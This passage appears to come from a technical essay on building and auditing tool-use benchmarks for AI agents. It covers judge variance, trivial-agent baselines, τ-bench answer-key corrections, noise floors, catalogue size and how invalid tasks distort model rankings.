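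The variation between these runs comes from both the agent and the judge. The agent may take a different route each time. The evaluator uses a language model to list the key points of the task, then uses a model to judge whether the attempt met them. The list is new for every run, so the same attempt could pass under one list and fail under another. The default judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the LiveMCPBench paper recommends, so the recommended setup may be more stable.

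The live servers may have contributed too. If each task passed or failed independently of the others, the standard deviation at this average couldn't exceed about 4.7 points. It would normally be well below that, because agents nearly always pass some tasks and nearly always fail others. With 23 runs, the 5.4 could be a little high by chance, but something that affects many tasks at once, such as a server outage, could also have raised it.

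A builder can separate the judge's variation from the agent's by saving a set of attempts and scoring them again. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, did this for two models. Scoring the same attempts three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three complete reruns gave 1.21 and 0.70, and the models' ranks didn't change. Three runs give only a rough estimate, which may be why the second model's scores varied less across complete reruns than across repeated scoring of the same attempts.

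A judge can also be unreliable on individual tasks while the total score barely changes. In an audit of official evaluators, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Tool-Veritas) ran MCP-Atlas's judge twice on identical input for each of 500 tasks. The verdict changed on 72 tasks, even with the judge's randomness setting at zero. If those changes were equally likely to go in either direction, they would typically move the total by less than two points. But they would often mislead a developer who reads individual failures to decide what to fix.

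The same judge made mistakes that a second run might not reveal. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it rejected numbers 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers 6% off on 40. Testing a judge on answers known to be right or wrong is therefore as important as testing whether it gives the same verdict twice.

Builders need more runs to detect smaller differences in score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that coding agents' scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run was used, so a gain of two or three points from one run may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of a 500-task coding benchmark in which detecting a two-point gain took about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36. Halving the difference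 quadruples the number of runs needed. These figures would differ for a tool-use benchmark with fewer tasks or a noisier judge.

Repeating a test with the same setup shows how much the score varies by chance. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also makes small changes to the prompt, because a score that is stable with one wording may change with another. Neither method detects a mistake that affects every run equally, such as the $1,628 answer key, which would cause a correct agent to fail every time.

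### Testing agents that ought to fail

In their 2025 study of best practices, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's original airline tasks and 6.0% on its retail tasks. Another agent, which answered every request by printing all the data, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. It passed a few extra tasks because the evaluator only checked whether the reply contained a short piece of text, such as "4".

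An evaluator can't simply subtract these percentages from a real agent's score, because most of the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing are requests it should refuse, and a real agent can fail those by changing a booking when it shouldn't. Refusing correctly is a useful skill, but a check of the final database can't distinguish an agent that read the fare rules and refused from one that never replied. To tell them apart, the evaluator would also have to check that the agent looked up the booking and explained the refusal.

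Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of trivial agents alongside those of real ones. This is one of the easiest checks to run, since an agent that does nothing needs no model. It can reveal tasks that can be passed without doing the work, but not tasks that a correct agent would fail.

A stricter version of the check uses attempts that are almost right. Zhang and colleagues took the reference solution for each of 146 airline and banking tasks from τ-bench and removed one step or changed one argument to a neighboring value. The evaluator should fail all of these near-misses. On 89 tasks, it failed them all, failed the do-nothing agent, and passed the correct solutions. On 33 others, it failed the do-nothing agent but passed at least one near-miss, and it caught only 53% of the near-misses per task on average. On 23 of the remaining tasks, all of them airline tasks, the do-nothing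 agent received full marks.

Zhang and colleagues also added a harmless extra lookup to each correct solution, and the evaluator never failed a solution because of it. But such a small change doesn't test whether the evaluator accepts a different way of reaching the same result or different wording in the reply. The check also can't reveal errors in the reference solution, because all of these attempts come from it.

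### Later corrections to τ-bench

Finding wrong reference solutions requires people to read the policies. For *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench by hand. They estimated that errors in the benchmark had prevented any agent from scoring above about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required a $150 certificate. In a retail task, the answer key required exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 airline requests and 53 of the 115 retail requests lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer with two credit cards might ask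 to pay with "the credit card" when the evaluator accepted only one of them.

They corrected the keys, added the missing details and tested three models on both versions. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 Thinking 235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
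| GPT-5, medium effort | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 moved from last to first on the airline tasks after they were corrected. The original order was weak evidence, since six points is only three of the 50 tasks. On the corrected tasks, however, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Qwen3, a large difference that the original tasks did not show. GPT-5 gained 33.6 points, slightly more than the 30 points that the errors supposedly made impossible to earn. This suggests that the clearer requests also helped, though the small excess could be due to chance.

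Princeton HAL removed faulty tasks instead of repairing them, and its *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. The highest score on this set is 83.1%, compared with 58.8% on its page for the full set. Removing tasks avoids arguments about how to correct them, but each remaining task now counts for nearly four percentage points of the score.

In March 2026, Sierra included fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks in the third version of τ-bench. Many of the fixes came from Amazon's audit of the second version, and others from outside contributors, including Anthropic.

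In tests published in November 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing still got full marks on 23 airline tasks. Their set probably contains the corrected airline tasks, because it includes banking tasks, which first appeared in the third version. If there are still about 50 airline tasks, the agent passes nearly half of them, more than the 38% that Zhu and colleagues found.

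Correcting an answer key can create a task that an agent passes by doing nothing. The delayed-flight task, for example, no longer requires a certificate, so the correct final state is now an unchanged database. Amazon's other corrections sometimes had the opposite effect. Three airline tasks whose keys had listed no actions now require a cancellation, a flight change or a new booking. It is unclear whether these corrections explain the higher share, but the builder should rerun the do-nothing agent after every round of corrections.

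Corrections can also make a key too lenient. One of Amazon's revised keys accepts a new booking with 0, 3, 6 or 9 checked bags, where the original accepted only 0. This avoids failing an agent over a harmless difference, but the difference might matter to a customer who wanted no bags.

### Whether correct documentation is enough

A benchmark can pass all of these checks and still not measure the effect of documentation, because an agent may fail for other reasons even when the documentation is correct. Huang therefore checked whether an agent could get a near-perfect result on each of SPRING-5's 20 tools with the corrected, or "honest", documentation. Huang measured this with the cost index, where 1 means that the agent solved every task with the ideal number of calls.

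Huang looked at six runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and four with GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model. Six tools missed the ideal in at least one Luna run, and two in at least one Sol run. Only `event_count` missed it in all six Luna runs. Its index reached 1.46, although the agent finished every task. The corrected documentation mentions a confirming call that the task doesn't require, and Luna made this call about half the time.

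Unfinished tasks probably account for most of the other misses, although two tools each missed the ideal slightly in one Luna run with no unfinished tasks. In one Sol run, the tool `legacy_export` had an index of 20.2 because the agent left four tasks unfinished, and each counted as 25 calls. It met the ideal in the other three Sol runs, so the documentation was probably not at fault. A builder therefore needs several runs and a count of unfinished tasks to interpret this check.

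The check led Huang to abandon an earlier benchmark, SPRING-2, which used four public APIs. With correct documentation, the agent completed 51 of 60 tasks, and its cost was 3.43 times the ideal. An automatic method for rewriting documentation closed 58% of the gap between the original result and the ideal, while the correct documentation closed only 37%. If a rewrite does better than supposedly perfect documentation, either that documentation omits something useful or the tasks measure something else.

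This check can find tasks that remain difficult for reasons unrelated to the planted defect. It can't distinguish a faulty task from a model that is too weak to follow good instructions, so someone has to read the failures. It can also miss a mistake that the documentation and the answer key share. To reduce that risk, Huang computed the answers from the backend and had two engineers review each tool's defect and corrected text.

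### The noise floor for a single tool

To measure SPRING-5's noise floor, Huang compared repeated evaluations of the same tools with the same documentation. With Luna, in 95% of comparisons, a tool's cost in one evaluation was between 0.64 and 1.56 times its cost in another. A tool with a cost index of 10 could therefore have an index of 6.4 or 15.6 the next time. For Sol, the range was 0.71 to 1.41.

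Suppose a builder counts any decrease of more than 10% in a tool's cost as an improvement and any increase of more than 5% as harm. With Luna, about 12% of comparisons between identical texts would count as improvements and about 19% as harm. A claim that a new method improved three of 20 tools would therefore mean little without a measured noise floor.

The average over all tools is much steadier than the results for single tools. In two Luna runs with the degraded documentation, the overall index was 13.3 and 13.8. So the benchmark can detect a large overall improvement even though its results for single tools are unreliable.

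Huang also found that a shortcut for estimating the noise can be badly misleading. The shortcut uses only the tools whose documentation happened to stay unedited while various repair methods ran. For Sol, only 11 of the 20 tools ever met this condition. The estimate from those tools was that identical text produces an apparent improvement 0% of the time, while direct measurement gave a rate of 9.2%. The repair methods tended to edit a tool's documentation after something went wrong, so the unedited tools had unusually steady results.

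A builder of a tool-use benchmark who repeats only the tasks that ran smoothly, or leaves out those that timed out, will underestimate the noise in its scores. Repeating all the tasks, or a random sample of them, is safer. Even a good estimate of the noise shows only whether a difference in scores is larger than chance would produce, not whether it comes from the documentation, the model or a biased evaluator.

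### Tools that a stronger model already handles

A tool with a planted defect can't show the benefit of better documentation if the model already uses it correctly. Huang calls such tools duds and applies the label when a stronger model's cost index is below 1.35 with the degraded documentation. Four of SPRING-5's 20 tools met this condition with Sol, although their indexes with Luna were between 4.0 and 18.3. Huang recommends naming these tools in the results, because including them in an average makes every repair method look less effective for Sol.

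The list of duds has to change as models improve. SPRING-5 dates from September 2026, and a fifth of its tools were already unsuitable for testing Sol. Being a dud doesn't mean that a tool's documentation is good, because the defects can still harm users of weaker models.

Huang applied the same rule to individual queries in BFCL's user-contributed part. Of the 323 queries analysed, Sol answered 200, or 62%, correctly from the documentation as BFCL shipped it. Luna correctly answered 94.5% of those 200 but only two of 98 others. Huang excluded the remaining 25 because they belonged to two functions that each had at least one answer key that didn't fit the function's schema. Luna's overall score of 59.1% therefore combines queries it nearly always gets right with others it almost never does.

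This split partly explains why rewriting BFCL's documentation seemed to help so little. Huang tested two versions of a method that reviews an agent's attempts and rewrites the descriptions. One reviewed attempts that a model judge had marked as poor, and the other reviewed attempts on a schedule.

| Queries | Luna's original score | Change after reviewing poor attempts | Change after scheduled reviews |
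|---|---|---|---|
| All 323 | 59.1% | +3.4 points | +1.9 points |
| 200 that Sol answered | 94.5% | +3.0 points | 0 |
| 98 that Sol didn't answer | 2.0% | +5.1 points | +6.1 points |

Huang argues that the 200 easy queries diluted the benefit. This fits the results for scheduled reviews, where the whole gain came from the difficult queries. The explanation is less convincing for the other version, which gained about six correct answers on the easy queries and five on the difficult ones. Luna had originally missed 11 of the easy queries, so it had room to improve on them. Only the 6.1-point gain, which amounts to six answers, is clearly distinguishable from zero within either group of queries.

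A correct answer from a stronger model doesn't prove that the documentation was sufficient. The model may have guessed an undocumented rule or been trained on the benchmark's answers. Such training is a greater concern for a public benchmark like BFCL than for SPRING-5, which Huang wrote after both models were released.

Removing every query that a strong model can answer would also raise the share of queries with faulty keys. Huang found faulty requests or keys in 12% of all 323 queries, but in 32% of the 121 that neither model answered. A builder who wants a harder benchmark should therefore read the remaining tasks to check whether they are hard only because they are faulty.

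In τ-bench's retail domain, the agent using the original documentation already made the ideal number of calls for all seven tools that Huang tested, so no method for repairing that documentation could have shown a gain.

Huang's test measured how efficiently an agent used individual tools, while τ-bench also requires the agent to follow the shop's policies and deal with a customer, so the result doesn't show that agents have solved τ-bench's shop. A benchmark can be useful for testing those other skills even if it can no longer test documentation.

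## Deciding how many APIs and tasks to include

The size of a tool-use benchmark can mean the number of APIs its tasks cover, the number of tools in the catalogue during one task, or the number of tasks that count toward the score. These counts from Guo and colleagues, who built Trace-Free+, show that a benchmark can be large by one measure and small by another.

| Benchmark | APIs covered | Tools in the catalogue per task, on average | Tasks |
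|---|---|---|---|
| RestBench, film database | 54 | 54 | 100 |
| StableToolBench, largest single-group set | 820 | 5.3 | 163 |
| StableToolBench, smallest multi-group set | 44 | 5.8 | 61 |
| BFCL v2, user-contributed part | 739 | 3.0 | 2,251 |

Most of ToolBench's 16,464 APIs have no effect on a score. Guo and colleagues' API counts for the six sets of solvable tasks in StableToolBench add up to 2,756, so the sets include at most that many different APIs, about a sixth of the collection.

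Duplicates can inflate a count too. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) counts two tools as duplicates if their names and full descriptions match. An earlier version of that analysis removed duplicates within each file but not across files, which raised one of its figures by 14 points.

### What a larger benchmark gains

A benchmark with more APIs is more likely to include unusual ones. Suppose 2% of APIs split long results into pages in an odd way. A random sample of 50 APIs has a 36% chance of containing none of them (0.98⁵⁰), while a sample of 200 has a 2% chance.

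More tasks reduce chance error. If a model passes 60% of tasks and the tasks are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points with 100 tasks, 5 with 400 and 2.4 with 1,600. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, so each extra task soon adds little precision.

A moderately sized benchmark can often identify the best model if its lead is large. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) describes a benchmark of 899 knowledge questions. When its builders repeatedly drew half of the questions at random, the same model came first in 94% of the draws. They warn, however, that gaps below about two points aren't reliable. The test also somewhat overstates how stable the ranking is, because each half is part of the full set it is compared with.

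A smaller benchmark is easier for people to check. For each task, someone has to read the request, make the API calls and confirm the answer key, so the work grows with the number of tasks. The choice between 500 checked tasks and 2,000 unchecked ones depends on how much the invalid tasks distort the results.

### How invalid tasks change a score

A task is invalid if a correct attempt can fail it or an incorrect one can pass it. Let q be the share of invalid tasks, p a model's pass rate on the valid tasks and r its pass rate on the invalid ones. Out of N tasks, the model passes (1 − q)Np valid tasks and qNr invalid ones. Dividing the total by N gives the score:

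```text
score = (1 - q)p + qr
```

For two models, A and B, the gap between their scores is therefore:

```text
gap = (1 - q)(pA - pB) + q(rA - rB)
```

If both models pass the same share of invalid tasks, the last term is zero and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − q. For StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues kept 765 of the 1,100 tasks in ToolBench's test set after three models voted on which were solvable. If the vote was right every time, 335 tasks were invalid and q is about 0.30, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 7.

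The smaller set also separates models better. Suppose model A passes 70% of the valid tasks, model B passes 60%, and each passes 30% of the invalid ones by luck. On all 1,100 tasks, they score 58% and 51%. If their results are independent, the standard error of this 7-point gap is about 2.1 points, so the gap is 3.3 standard errors. On the 765 valid tasks alone, the standard error rises to 2.4 points, but the gap grows to 10 points, or 4.1 standard errors. A benchmark with the same share of invalid tasks would need about 1,700 tasks to separate the models this well.

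The advantage is smaller if no model can pass an invalid task, because those tasks would all be ties and a task-by-task comparison could ignore them. The vote was also imperfect, so some of the 335 rejected tasks were probably valid and some of the 765 accepted tasks were probably invalid.

The damage is worse when the models pass different shares of the invalid tasks. Let q be 0.3, and let A pass 70% of the valid tasks and B 60%, as before. Now suppose A passes 30% of the invalid tasks and B passes 60%:

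```text
A: 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58
B: 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.60
```

The weaker model scores higher. Adding more tasks of the same quality won't fix this, because N doesn't appear in the formula, and it would make the wrong result look more certain. With 1,000 tasks, B's two-point lead is smaller than one standard error, so a careful reader would ignore it. With 10,000 tasks, the same lead is nearly three standard errors, and most researchers would accept it as real.

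The formula also shows what share of invalid tasks could reverse a ranking. In the worst case, B passes every invalid task and A passes none. A still leads if the share of invalid tasks, q, is less than d/(1 + d), where d is A's true lead. The limit is about 9% for a lead of 10 points and about 2% for a lead of two points. The second limit is far below the error rates that audits of tool-use benchmarks have found. The worst case is unlikely, but a narrow lead on an unchecked benchmark is reliable only if the invalid tasks don't favor B nearly that much.

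Models may score differently on invalid tasks for several reasons. If a tool is missing, one model may report this and fail, while another makes up an answer that a lenient judge accepts. If a language model wrote the answer key, a related model may repeat its mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that a reward model, which scores other models' answers, stood out for agreeing with answers that the audit had flagged as wrong. The paper suggests that public benchmarks can influence the data used to train such models.

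τ-bench's airline tasks are another likely example, since correcting them moved GPT-5 from behind Qwen3 to well ahead of it. Invalid tasks that affected both models equally would have shrunk GPT-5's lead but not reversed it, although chance may explain part of the reversal.

### Tasks that share an API

Even valid tasks may provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. If a model gets a hotel API's date format wrong, it may fail all 20 tasks that use the API. Those failures reflect one weakness, but a simple margin-of-error calculation assumes they are independent.

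Survey statisticians' standard correction for correlated results is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to AI benchmarks whose prompts come from a few templates. Let m be the number of tasks per API and ρ the correlation between results on tasks that share an API. When ρ is 0, results on tasks that share an API are no more alike than results on any other tasks, and when ρ is 1, a model passes or fails all of an API's tasks together.

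```text
design effect = 1 + (m - 1)ρ
effective number of tasks = number of tasks / design effect
```

With 1,000 tasks spread evenly over 50 APIs, each API has 20 tasks (m = 20). If results on tasks that share an API have a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 tasks give about as much information as 208 independent ones. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so it is more than twice as wide as it would be if all the tasks were independent.

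| Tasks | APIs | Tasks per API | Effective number of tasks if ρ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 208 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 227 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 556 |
| 400 | 200 | 2 | 333 |

Doubling the number of tasks on the same 50 APIs adds little information once each API has many tasks, because results on tasks that share an API are correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, the 50 APIs can provide no more information than 50/0.2 = 250 independent tasks, however many tasks are written. A set of 400 tasks spread evenly over 200 APIs is therefore more informative than 2,000 tasks on 50 APIs.

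The same problem can affect existing benchmarks. Huang used a part of BFCL with 637 requests but only 20 functions. If ρ were 0.2 there too, those requests would give about as much information as 89 independent ones.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and the true correlation varies widely. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of code editing, ran each of 36 tasks 13 times under each condition. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome, which corresponds to a ρ between about 0.1 and 0.95. The paper concludes that more tasks would have helped, but more repeats of the same tasks would not. A builder therefore has to estimate the correlation from the benchmark's own results. Comparing two models requires the correlation of the differences between their results, which may be lower if both models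 struggle with the same APIs.

The correction also depends on what the score is meant to cover. It matters when the score is used to draw conclusions about APIs in general, but not when a company that uses exactly 50 APIs tests all of them, because those APIs aren't a sample.

A builder can calculate the margin of error by resampling whole APIs, with all their tasks, instead of individual tasks. Huang did this for SPRING-5, and the software library *evalci* (2026) automates it. The result is less reliable with few APIs. According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models' cultural values, common methods for grouped data tend to understate uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups.

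SPRING-5's 20 tools are too few for many comparisons. Huang simulated how often the benchmark would detect a true difference between two methods of repairing documentation, measured by how much each changes the agent's costs. It would detect a difference of 0.20 in this cost ratio 54% of the time and a difference of 0.10 only 19%. Detecting them 80% of the time, a common target, would take about 39 tools for the larger difference and 162 for the smaller.

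These numbers follow closely from a rule of thumb that works for other benchmarks too:

```text
APIs needed = 8 × (spread / difference)²
```

The spread is the standard deviation of the difference across APIs, which was 0.45 for SPRING-5. For a difference of 0.20, the rule gives 8 × (0.45/0.20)², or about 40 APIs. More tasks per API would help only to the extent that the spread comes from noise within each API. Huang therefore does not claim to rank the three weakest repair methods, which closed between 1% and 13% of the cost gap.

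### Evidence from training data

Iskander and colleagues found errors in most of ToolBench's training examples, then tested whether removing the faulty ones produces a better model. They trained versions of LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on different subsets of the examples and evaluated them on the 420 requests they had repaired or found sound.

| Training examples | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
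| 10,000 chosen at random | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.39 |
| 10,000 that met all six quality criteria | 0.52 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
| 10,000 that met the criteria and worked well as examples in a prompt | 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| The original 73,000 | 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.49 |

Training on the best 10,000 examples produced a better model than training on the full 73,000. Quantity still helped, as the full set scored 10 points higher than a random 10,000, but the best 10,000 scored 19 points higher than the random ones. On ToolAlpaca, which had fewer errors to begin with, 2,000 filtered examples reached 0.55 and the original 4,200 reached 0.56. That test had only 100 requests, too few to detect a small difference in either direction.

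This result supports a small, checked benchmark only indirectly, because errors have different effects in training and test data. A training example with one wrong argument may teach a model a bad habit but can still teach it something about planning, whereas the same mistake in an answer key can make a correct attempt fail. The filters also used some of the same criteria as the repair of the test set, so the filtered training examples may have resembled the test more closely. Iskander and colleagues didn't measure how diverse the examples were, and diversity is one of the main reasons for wanting a large benchmark.

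Studies of other kinds of test offer more direct evidence. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) added low-quality questions to benchmarks that combine images and text, then used statistical models to choose small subsets that largely avoided them. On the MMMU benchmark, the ranking from a subset of 3% of the questions had a correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from the original benchmark.

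Choosing tasks because they separate models well can also change how the models rank. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the selected subsets spread models further apart than the full benchmarks did, but on the mathematics benchmark MATH, agreement with the full ranking fell to between 0.72 and 0.75 for some selections, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both selection methods also need results from many models, and the builder of a new benchmark doesn't have those results yet.

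### How many tools to put in the catalogue

A larger catalogue makes the model choose among more tools and adds documentation to the prompt, even if the tasks stay the same. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) argues that the decision to show a model every available tool matters, since the size of the catalogue can substantially change the model's success rate.

Several studies have kept the tasks fixed while adding tools. Huang added tools that were mostly unrelated to the task, and Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, added tools from unrelated fields to BFCL tasks. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for earth-science agents, added specialized tools with overlapping ways to analyse the same data. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, added near-copies of the right tools, but for a different workspace, region or collection. *Self-Evolving Agents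 via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) added made-up tools and tested small open models.

| Study | Tools in the catalogue | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | From 1 to 10 | No clear change in the cost index |
| Patel and colleagues | From only the tools needed to 128 | 2.3 points lower on average for 14 models |
| *EarthVerse* | From 6 to 170 | 9.8 points lower |
| Xu and colleagues | From 8 to 128 | 12.3 points lower on average for 21 model setups |
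| *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* | From 15 to 120 | 16.9 points lower for Qwen2.5 7B |

Adding unrelated tools seems to lower scores only slightly. Patel and colleagues used only 31 tasks per condition, so a difference of 2.3 points is less than one task per model. Adding similar tools seems to lower scores more, and *EarthVerse* attributes its decline to overlap between tools because the score didn't fall steadily as the catalogue grew. But these studies used different models and tasks, so the table alone isn't enough to conclude that similarity causes the larger drop.

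The results from Xu and colleagues show how easily a loss seen with a larger catalogue can have another cause. Their test software limited each response to 1,024 tokens, including reasoning for some models. With 128 tools, some models used up the limit before making a call. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit sixteenfold for the six setups that reached it most often, the loss from the larger catalogue shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. The eight setups that never reached the limit had changed by less than three points in either direction. The limit doesn't explain every loss, since one setup lost 18 points although it rarely ran out of tokens. A benchmark with a large catalogue should therefore report its token limits and how often each model reached them.

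A very large catalogue may not fit in the prompt. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), an agent solved nine of ten tasks with either 42 or 200 tools but couldn't run with 2,000, because their documentation exceeded the model's context. The usual solution is to add a search step, but the search program then affects the score. When Xu and colleagues registered 2,048 tools, a simple word-matching search found all the required tools in only 19% of cases, while a search that first chose the right service found them in 78%. A model can't call a tool that the search doesn't return, so the benchmark should report search failures separately.

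Larger catalogues may also make good documentation more valuable. Guo and colleagues, who built Trace-Free+, added up to 150 tools to each multi-step task in StableToolBench. With their rewritten descriptions, the success rate averaged over the catalogue sizes was 61% higher than with the original text, and it fell 29% less as the catalogue grew. Both figures are relative, so an increase from 10% to 16% of tasks would be a 60% gain. About nine in ten of the added tools were random ones from other categories. Guo and colleagues chose this mix because the descriptions made little difference in harder catalogues, so the gains may not carry over to a catalogue full of similar tools.

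Rewriting did less well in Huang's tests with 5 and 10 tools. The hand-written honest descriptions worked as well as they did for a single tool, but some machine rewrites led to calls to the wrong tool. All of these mistakes involved the same two tools, the most similar pair in the benchmark. A benchmark that shows the model one tool at a time would not have revealed this side effect.

A benchmark's catalogue should resemble the ones agents use. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey of 1,470 MCP servers, found that most had four or fewer tools, though GitHub's had 91 and the largest had 256. An agent often connects to several servers at once, and their tools can overlap. In the survey, 775 tools shared a name with another tool, and 32 servers had a tool called "search". *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), which draws on 367,174 tool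 records from five registries, found that tools with the same name and similar descriptions often take different parameters.

A builder could run the same tasks with, say, 5, 20 and 100 tools, and include some close alternatives to the correct tools at each size. Adding tools takes less work than adding tasks, since nobody has to write an answer key for each new tool. But the existing answer keys have to accept any close alternative that could also complete the task.

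### What filtering leaves out

Removing bad tasks makes a benchmark's scores more trustworthy but can also narrow what the benchmark covers. A strict filter on documentation would remove most real APIs. For example, a benchmark limited to the MCP tools that passed every check in Hasan and colleagues' rubric would keep about 25 of 856 tools.

If a benchmark leaves out poorly documented APIs, the remaining ones may be much easier to use. Suppose 40% of the APIs an agent encounters are poorly documented, and the agent succeeds on 50% of tasks with those and 70% of tasks with the others. Its overall success rate is 62%, but it would score 70% on a benchmark without the poorly documented APIs. The higher figure is correct as long as the benchmark's builder describes it as a measure of how well the agent uses well-documented APIs.

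StableToolBench's solvability filter reduced the share of tasks that combine several groups of APIs from 45% to 38%. A model that passed 60% of single-group tasks and 40% of multi-group tasks would score about 51% on the original set and about 52% on the filtered set, even though the model had not improved. The builder can correct for this by reporting scores for the two kinds of task separately or by weighting them to match the original mix.

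Repairing a task usually preserves more coverage than deleting it. If an API's description lacks a date format, the benchmark builder can add it and keep the API. If the API has shut down, the builder can look for a replacement that requires the same kind of work.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A builder with limited time has to decide how many APIs to prepare, how many tasks to write for each, and how thoroughly to check them. Survey statistics provides a formula for the number of tasks per API that gives the smallest margin of error for the money:

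```text
tasks per API = √((cost per API / cost per task) × (1 - ρ) / ρ)
```

Suppose it takes four hours to audit an API and get it working, and one hour to write and check a task. If ρ is 0.2, the best number is √(4 × 4), or four tasks per API. With 400 hours, the options compare as follows:

| Tasks per API | APIs | Tasks | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 125 |
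| 20 | 16 | 320 | 67 |

Writing 20 tasks for each API produces the largest benchmark but the least information. The best number of tasks per API rises when each API takes more work to prepare, as it does when engineers build APIs by hand.

The builder could also skip the checks. If checking takes half of the hour spent on each task, the same budget would cover 57 APIs with six unchecked tasks each. Those 342 tasks have an effective number of 171, compared with 125 for the checked set. But if 30% are invalid, the gap between models shrinks to 0.7 of its true size, and the effective number for telling models apart falls to about 84 (171 × 0.7²). Skipping the checks is better only if fewer than about 15% of the tasks are invalid, and even then the models may pass different shares of the invalid ones.

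Few builders know in advance what percentage of their tasks are invalid, so it makes sense to spend the first part of the budget estimating it. The builder can draft tasks for a varied set of APIs, pick 50 at random and have two people check them thoroughly. If 15 are invalid, the true share is probably between 19% and 44%, and most of the remaining budget should go to checking. If all 50 are sound, the share could still be as high as 6%, which is too low to reverse the order of two models 10 points apart but high enough to reverse the order of two models two points apart. Ruling out a share above 2% would take about 150 sound tasks in a row.

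The pilot should also include several tasks for some of the APIs and at least two quite different models. The results can be used to estimate ρ roughly and to check whether one model passes more of the invalid tasks than another. If one does, writing more unchecked tasks to rank the models would waste money.

Benchmark builders can still use unchecked tasks for exploration. For example, a builder might publish a ranking based on 200 checked tasks and run another 1,000 unchecked ones to find APIs where models fail unusually often. The builder would then read those failures, repair any faulty tasks and add a random sample of the sound ones to the checked set. Adding only the tasks that models failed would make the benchmark harder than the work it should represent.
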